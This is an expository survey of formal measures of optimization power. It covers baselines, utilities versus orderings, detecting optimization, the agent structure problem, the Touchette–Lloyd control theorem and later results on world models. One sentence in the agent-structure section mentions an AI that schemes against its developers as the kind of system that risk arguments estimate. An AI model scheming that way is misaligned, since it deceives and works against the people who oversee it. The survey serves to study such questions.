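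A critic replied that the untidy room without the robot exists only in the observer's mind. The robot's defender then proposed setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without it as a control, and recording what happens. This makes the comparison physical, but the experimenter still has to choose a baseline. If the room stays untidy in a single control run, the estimated baseline probability of a tidy room is zero and the robot is credited with infinitely many bits. To get a figure like 1/2,048, the experimenter has to repeat the control under varying conditions and decide which conditions to include. The experimenter also has to decide whether an empty floor, a broken robot or a person takes the robot's place.

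The same difficulty arises in *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished critique of several definitions of optimization. If the model of the system includes the agent, the baseline already contains the agent's effects. To exclude them, someone has to intervene on the model to remove the agent, which requires knowing where the agent is.

Doing without a baseline would be worse. One commenter imagined a list of outcomes where the laws of physics hold in the first and break in different ways in a vast number of others. If every outcome counts equally, anything that leads to the first gets a very high score as an optimizer. A baseline that gives the other outcomes almost no probability reduces that score to almost zero.

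The choice of baseline also affects how the measure treats difficulty. A reader described two adjacent buttons, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but measured against all possible worlds, pressing the first scores far more bits. The reader added that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and thought that finding the right baseline was the entire problem. If the baseline is a random press of one of the two buttons, the better choice is worth 1 bit. The remaining bits are due to whatever built the button and connected it to the world. The two baselines suit different questions, and the measure is misleading when someone uses the wrong baseline for their question.

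Even with a suitable baseline, the bits do not measure effort, as the MP3 file showed. In the discussion under Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one reader complained that a program that tries every option would get the highest possible score. Armstrong replied that a machine due to be smashed in a year scores zero if it is still searching by then, so the score reflects time limits when they affect the result. Yudkowsky proposes dividing the bits by the resources used, but *Robust Constraint* notes that this requires putting all resources on a single scale.

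### Ordering or utility

Armstrong mainly objected that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. In his view, an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter thought this was a strength of the measure, because such a case shows that the problem leaves little room for improvement. Suppose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization gets nearly all the value, and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. The number of bits does not measure this difference in value, so judging how much an optimizer changes things that matter requires looking at the values as well.

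The measure could instead be built from utilities, but they have no natural unit or zero. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them changes none of an agent's choices, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes no temperature. Altair ran into this problem in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012) when he tried to define optimization power from the rate at which expected utility changes. The best formula he found divides this rate by the absolute value of the expected utility. He disliked it because the absolute value seemed arbitrary and the formula is undefined when expected utility is zero. The result also depends on where zero is set. A rise from 10 to 11 counts as 10%, but if we add 90 to every utility, the same rise counts as 1%.

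*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a measure based on how far each outcome's utility is above that of the worst outcome. It takes the expected value of this difference under the baseline and asks what fraction comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 9, the best accounts for 9/10 of the total and scores 0.15 bits (−log2 0.9). Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening reduces the best outcome's share to about a third and raises its score to 1.58 bits. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the score approaches Yudkowsky's original measure, which in this case is log2 3. The post rejects the measure because of this sensitivity, though it describes the effect as a loss of credit for optimizing.

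A follow-up in August 2023 proved that the search had little room left. It listed six requirements for a measure of how much an action optimizes:

- It varies continuously with the probabilities and utilities.
- Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number does not change it.
- Adding a constant to them does not change it either.
- It is zero when the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
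- It is higher for an action with higher expected utility.
- For a random choice between two actions, it is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Only expected utility, with its zero at the baseline and some rule for choosing the unit, meets all six requirements. The averaging requirement means that the measure must be the expected value of some score for individual outcomes. This score has to rank every gamble as the utilities do, so by a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern it must be the same utility function up to unit and zero. The baseline fixes the zero. There is still room for an ingenious choice of unit, but a measure that differs in more than its unit probably has to give up a requirement.

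Yudkowsky's measure can give a higher average score to an action with lower expected utility. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that produces the worst or best outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of only 2 but averages 0.79 bits.

Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up averaging instead. His measure is the smallest disturbance to the baseline distribution that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility. Extra changes that don't improve the result therefore don't raise the score. He measures disturbance with the same mismatch penalty as Wentworth's formula. With two equally likely outcomes, raising the chance of the better one to 75% scores 0.21 bits, and raising it to 99% scores 2.33. Making it certain scores infinitely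 many bits, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives 1.

Altair avoids these problems by denying that optimization needs utilities. In his view, agents need them to choose between uncertain outcomes. Suppose there are five states, ranked from A (worst) to E (best). One action leads to B with probability 30% and D with probability 70%, and another leads to A with probability 40% and E with probability 60%. The ranking alone doesn't determine which action is better. If the states are equally spaced in value, the two actions are equally good. If the gap between D and E is larger than the other gaps, which remain equal, the second action is better. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly stepping in the direction that reduces error, never faces such a choice, and neither does natural selection.

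*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), written during the research program AI Safety Camp, argues that anyone who wants to compare optimizers still faces the choice. Nearly every realistic environment is uncertain to the observer, so two agents usually differ in how likely they are to reach various states. Comparing whole trajectories is also difficult, because ranks can't be averaged over time. Using the highest rank reached favors an agent that gets there only once, while using the lowest favors one that merely prevents decline. Altair's bits can be averaged and added up, but then the best optimizer is the one that maximizes a sum of rewards, and according to the post, the ordering probably no longer contributes anything.

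Altair replies in a footnote to the post that he never adds up scores along a trajectory, because only the later state matters. If an agent cares that something happened in the past, its memory of the event is part of the present state. This answers the problem of time but not that of uncertainty. Dovetail concedes in *Order-theoretic optimization* that comparing how strongly two trajectories optimize typically requires adding something to the ordering, such as a probability measure or a utility function.

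Yudkowsky had suggested a compromise in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If the utilities are known, one can rank plans by expected utility and ask what fraction of all possible plans would do at least as well as a given plan. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change the measure, and the measure handles uncertain outcomes correctly. But it still doesn't show how much better one plan is than another, and it needs a baseline over plans.

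### Choosing the ordering afterward

The definitions allow any ordering, so someone could wait to see where a system ends up and then declare that state the best. If there are a million equally likely states, the system would score about 20 bits wherever it went. With continuous states, it would score infinitely many. Altair raises this problem in *Draft: Detecting optimization*. He answers, as he does for the run of 20 heads, that a target with a short description starts out more probable.

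A short calculation supports him. Suppose everyone has to write the ordering in a prefix code agreed on in advance, and its length in bits is subtracted from the score. Under the baseline, the chance of scoring at least b bits on any given ordering is at most 2^−b. If the ordering takes c bits to write, the chance that the score exceeds c by k bits or more is at most 2^−c × 2^−k. In a prefix code, the terms 2^−c for all the orderings add up to at most 1. The chance that at least one ordering gives a surplus of k bits or more is therefore at most 2^−k, even if someone searches for the ordering after seeing the outcome.

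For 20 coin flips, an ordering that ranks one irregular sequence highest generally takes about 20 bits to describe, and that sequence scores 20 bits, so the score doesn't exceed the description length. If "more heads is better" takes 8 bits to describe, then 20 heads leave a surplus of 12 bits, and a fair coin would produce a surplus that large at most once in 4,096 tries on average. In the continuous case, specifying an arbitrary final state exactly takes infinitely many bits, so the infinite score now requires an infinitely long description.

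Altair adds that if an optimizer stores its ordering, the ordering must fit inside the optimizer, which is only part of the system. The ordering must therefore be much shorter than a description of the system's whole state. This limits what a rocket's computer can aim for, but it doesn't apply to a crater, which stores no ordering.

Altair's detector compares the final state with what chance would have produced. Text in a human language is far more compressible than random data, so the novel on the disk counts as evidence of optimization, even though writing it made the disk's contents more complex. If the novelist encrypts the file with a short key, a short program can still produce it by generating the text and then encrypting it, but an observer without the key would probably see only random digits. A practical detector can therefore miss optimization that the theoretical one, which uses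 the shortest program, would find.

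## Whether reducing entropy requires a model of the environment

The crater and the rocket both bring about unlikely outcomes, but only the rocket has to sense where it is. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair suggests that a process that succeeds in a wide range of worlds would have to build a model of which world it is in and choose its actions accordingly. Proving this is one of the research problems he lists. Another is how to tell whether a machine-learning system is or contains an agent, which could help with safety evaluations.

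Dovetail's wiki page *Agent structure problem* describes the general idea as a conjecture, not yet formalized, that a system behaving like an agent is probably built like one. Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about it in 2019. John Wentworth made it better known with *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for progress.

A commenter on Wentworth's post considered some possible counterexamples. A nuclear bomb reliably changes many distant objects, but it scatters them over many states instead of steering them into a few. A pathogen is a harder case because it steers a whole population toward coughing without planning. However, it works only in certain kinds of host, so it isn't a counterexample to Altair's version of the claim, which concerns success in a wide range of worlds.

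### Behavior and structure

Altair set out the problem in more detail in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). He says a system shows agent behavior if its presence moves the world off its default course and toward a specific target. His working hypothesis is that agent structure has three parts: a world model that starts out uncertain and updates as observations arrive, a planning module that finds possible actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values that determines which result is preferred. He calls anything that turns observations into actions a "policy", whether or not it has these parts.

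Many arguments about dangerous AI describe a type of system, such as an AI that schemes against its developers, and then rely on an informal estimate of how common that type is among the systems that training could produce. Altair's motive is to replace these estimates with proper counting arguments. He would be just as excited by a disproof, in the form of a policy that performs well almost everywhere but has no agent structure.

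Altair sketches a theorem based on running every policy in some large class in every environment in another class, scoring the results, discarding the policies that score too low, and looking for what the rest have in common. The environments have to be varied, because if they were all mazes without loops, a policy of always following the left wall would reach every exit without a model.

Look-up tables are a more serious obstacle. For any good policy, a table listing the right action after every possible series of observations behaves identically. Such tables are enormous, since ten possible observations per step give 10^20 rows after 20 steps. Altair would exclude them by limiting the length of a policy's description, while keeping the limit loose enough to allow agents. Another option is to test policies in new environments for which a table has no rows.

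Altair hopes for a theorem that would give the minimum amount of agent structure a policy must have, given its length, running time and performance. He doesn't call this a conjecture because he hasn't yet defined "amount of agent structure".

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

A narrower question does have an exact answer. It replaces "behaves like an agent" with "reduces the Shannon entropy of the environment", and "contains a model" with "has information about the environment". The answer comes from control theory, the study of devices such as thermostats and autopilots. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved that

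ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I

The terms are as follows:

- ΔH is the entropy of the environment's state before the controller acts, minus its entropy afterward.
- I is the mutual information between the initial state and the action. This is the number of bits by which learning the action would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the initial state. It is zero for a blind controller, one whose action does not depend on the state.
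- ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any blind controller could achieve with the same set of actions, starting from any probability distribution over states.

A controller that removes k bits more entropy than ΔH_blind must therefore have at least k bits of information. The theorem covers a single step with finitely many states, including cases where the effect of each action is partly random.

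The 2000 paper describes the baseline only as the most that blind control can achieve. Touchette and Lloyd's second paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), specifies that the maximum is over all starting distributions, and its proof shows why. Whenever a sighted controller takes a particular action, it does what a blind controller that always took that action would do, but to a selected group of states. The entropy within the group can therefore fall by at most ΔH_blind. Sorting the states into groups accounts for the other I bits, and merging the groups afterward can't reduce the entropy further. Each group's distribution can be very different from the original one, so the baseline must cover those distributions too.

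### One bit

Suppose the environment is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it or flip it. A blind controller removes no entropy, because the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the controller does. A controller with a perfect sensor can flip the bit whenever it reads 1, so the bit always ends up as 0. The controller has then used 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy.

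Touchette and Lloyd also consider a faulty sensor. If it is wrong 11% of the time and the controller follows the same rule, the bit ends up as 1 exactly when the sensor was wrong. A bit that is 1 with probability 11% has an entropy of 0.5 bits. The controller has therefore removed 0.5 bits of entropy, and its actions carry 0.5 bits of information about the initial state.

A controller can also have information about the bit and still do worse than if it had left the bit alone. If the bit is already 0 in 90% of cases, its entropy is 0.47 bits. The same sensor and rule still leave it at 1 in 11% of cases, which raises its entropy to 0.50 bits, even though the actions carry 0.2 bits of information about the bit's initial value.

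Adding a third action that sets the bit to 0, whatever it was before, lets a blind controller remove 1 bit, so ΔH_blind becomes 1 bit. The controller does this much as a crater gathers balls without sensing them. The theorem then no longer guarantees that any controller in this environment has information, not even one that ignores the new action and relies on its sensor.

In other environments every action adds entropy, so ΔH_blind is negative and a controller needs information just to keep entropy from rising. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x). At r = 3.7825, the distance between nearby values grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average, which adds 0.59 bits of entropy. Keeping x within a fixed range therefore takes at least 0.59 bits of new information per step. Touchette and Lloyd simulated about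 10,000 trajectories under a standard control method, with a sensor that reported x to a limited precision. The controlled range was always slightly wider than the theoretical minimum.

### How much the theorem reveals

A guessing game shows how far the guarantee can fall short of the truth. The environment is a string of five binary digits, and it becomes 00000 if the controller enters the same string. A wrong entry changes nothing in the mild version, but in the harsh version it replaces the environment's string with a random one other than 00000. The controller in the table sees the first four digits and always guesses that the fifth is 1, so it always has 4 bits of information.

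| Version | Possible starting strings | Entropy removed | ΔH_blind | Information guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | All 32 | 2.17 bits | 1 bit | 1.17 bits |
| Mild | The 16 that end in 1 | 4 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Harsh | All 32 | 1.52 bits | 0 bits | 1.52 bits |
| Harsh | The 16 that end in 1 | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |

An observer who can't see inside the controller gets a better estimate by testing it from several starting distributions and in an environment where acting without observation achieves little.

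In the harsh version, the theorem fails if the baseline uses only the actual starting distribution. Suppose the string is one of two, with equal probability. A controller that sees which one it is removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time and adds 2.48 bits of entropy. With −2.48 as the baseline, the inequality would be 1 ≤ −2.48 + 1, which is false. Allowing all starting distributions includes the case where the string is known in advance, which raises the baseline to 0. The inequality is then 1 ≤ 0 + 1, which holds.

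### What one observed bit can unlock

In 2023, Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can allow. He conjectured that observing n bits allows at most n additional bits of optimization. The conjecture is false, although it resembles the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. Wentworth published a counterexample himself.

He defines optimization differently, using a system that receives a randomly chosen goal, makes an observation, and acts. The number of bits of optimization is the most that someone could learn about the goal from the outcome. In the environment with one bit that can be flipped, this definition agrees with Touchette and Lloyd. A system that sees the bit can make it end up as 0 or 1, whichever the goal requires, and this counts as 1 bit of optimization. Without seeing the bit, the system can't influence its final value.

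In the counterexample, a million-bit message gets through only if the right 50-bit password comes with it, and otherwise the outcome is all zeros. A system that hasn't observed the password has about one chance in 10^15 of guessing it, so it conveys around a billionth of a bit on average, while a system that has observed it conveys a million bits. Even a one-bit password refutes the conjecture. Guessing it works half the time and conveys about 500,000 bits on average, so observing it adds another 500,000, and this gain grows without limit as the message gets longer. Wentworth then guessed that one observed bit can at most roughly double optimization, plus a small constant to cover cases like the flipped bit, where optimization rises from 0 to 1.

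The two results are compatible because Touchette and Lloyd measure how much uncertainty about the state disappears under one fixed policy, whereas Wentworth measures how many outcomes the system can choose between. If a controller can only reset a random bit to 0, it removes 1 bit of entropy but does 0 bits of optimization in Wentworth's sense, because the outcome is the same whatever the goal was.

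Suppose that only the lock's password is unknown at the start. The initial entropy is then 50 bits, so no controller can remove more than that, however long a message it can send. Now suppose that there are also a million random bits behind the lock, which a controller can overwrite if it enters the right password. A controller that knows the password now removes a million bits of entropy using 50 bits of information. But the baseline allows any starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the one that a blind controller enters, so ΔH_blind is also a million bits. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't guarantee that the controller has any information, even though a controller without the password would almost certainly fail.

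### Steering toward a goal

A controller can reduce Shannon entropy by making a bad outcome certain, so the theorem doesn't yet concern optimization in Altair's sense. The obvious repair is to replace entropy with expected utility, but LessWrong readers who tried this found that the inequality then holds even without the information term I. Some combination of a starting state and an action gives the largest gain in utility. A blind controller that always takes this action achieves that gain if it starts in that state, and no sighted controller can gain more. The inequality therefore doesn't show whether a controller needs information.

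A post from Dovetail's 2026 research fellowship takes another approach. Its goal is a target probability for each outcome, and the targets may depend on the circumstances. The loss L of a policy is the mismatch penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in Wentworth's formula for utility) between the target probabilities and those the policy produces, averaged over the circumstances. If the goal is for one outcome to be certain, the loss is the average of log2(1/p), where p is the probability of success in each circumstance. L_blind is the lowest loss that any policy can achieve without information about the circumstances. The main theorem has the form

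I ≥ L_blind − L − C√L

where I is the mutual information between the circumstances and the action, and C is a number that depends only on how the circumstances are distributed. Unlike Touchette and Lloyd's baseline, L_blind uses the actual distribution of circumstances. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many circumstances, actions and outcomes, but both the policy and the environment may be random. A more general version lets the baseline policy use part of the information, and I then counts only the rest.

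The case of a policy that meets its goal exactly, and so has zero loss, is easy to prove. Replacing it with a blind policy that chooses each action as often overall, but ignores the circumstances, can raise the loss by at most I. The blind policy's loss must be at least L_blind, so I is at least L_blind.

In one of the post's examples, it rains half the time, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. The goal is to be outside and suitably equipped. The best blind policy tosses a coin to decide about the umbrella and has a loss of 1 bit, so a policy that always succeeds needs at least 1 bit of information about the weather. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time in either weather has a loss of 0.01 bits, which is 0.99 bits less than the blind policy's. It can do this with only 0.92 bits of information, less than the reduction in loss, so the correction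 term C√L can't be left out.

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem guarantees nothing here. An agent that always stays at home removes all the entropy, because the outcome is the same every day, but it never achieves the goal. The new theorem also covers goals for which low entropy would be a mistake. In poker, for example, a good player has to raise, call and fold with certain probabilities, because opponents can exploit someone who always plays the same hand the same way.

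L_blind is also easier to compute than Touchette and Lloyd's baseline, which requires a search over all starting distributions. The post's second theorem gives a procedure that starts with all actions equally likely and repeatedly adjusts their probabilities. After T rounds, the result is within log2(number of actions)/T bits of L_blind. This requires the goal to be "fair", meaning that in every circumstance, each outcome with a positive target probability is possible under at least one action.

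The theorem is most useful for policies that come close to their goal, because the correction grows with the loss. The observer also has to choose the goal, just as they choose the ordering in Altair's measure.

### From information to a model

Neither theorem shows that a controller contains a model in Altair's sense. Noise-canceling headphones use a great deal of information about the surrounding sound to produce an inverted wave that cancels it, and they work better than earplugs, which use no such information. But the headphones don't consider different actions or predict their results. The single-bit controller is even simpler, because a wire from the sensor to the switch is enough to flip the bit whenever it is 1.

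The older "good regulator theorem", published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, has the same limitation. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, where the regulator is meant to minimize the entropy of an output. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for regulators with imperfect information about their environment. In the original theorem, being a model means little more than that the system's state determines the regulator's action, so the wire would count as a model. The theorem also describes only the best possible regulator, whereas Touchette and Lloyd's bound applies to worse ones too.

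Mutual information with the initial state is also different from knowledge of how the environment works, which a later result addresses. Suppose an environment has n states and m actions, and nothing is known in advance about which action is best in which state. Then any policy that earns the maximum reward over time carries n × log2 m bits of information about the environment's dynamics, for every reward function that isn't constant. With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits, but a list with one action for each state can hold all of them.

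The Dovetail fellowship post suggests a test that comes closer to detecting understanding. Suppose a policy reliably solves a Rubik's Cube, and an experimenter then prevents it from turning one face clockwise. Three counterclockwise turns have the same effect as one clockwise turn, so a policy that understands the cube should still solve it, in at most three times as many moves. If it gets stuck, it probably did not understand the cube as well as its earlier success suggested.

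*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result than any of these theorems. An agent that can generalize to many multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which can be extracted from its policy. To perform better or achieve more complex goals, the agent needs a more accurate model. The premise is also stronger, since a thermostat or a rocket with a single destination need not generalize in this way.

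Even this does not settle the agent structure problem. Altair asks whether the agent has a separate part that represents the world and a planner that uses it. Richens and colleagues extract the model from the policy, which specifies only what the agent does in each situation, so a look-up table with the same behavior would yield the same model. A theorem that answers Altair's question from behavior alone would still need some way to rule out look-up tables, such as his limit on description length.
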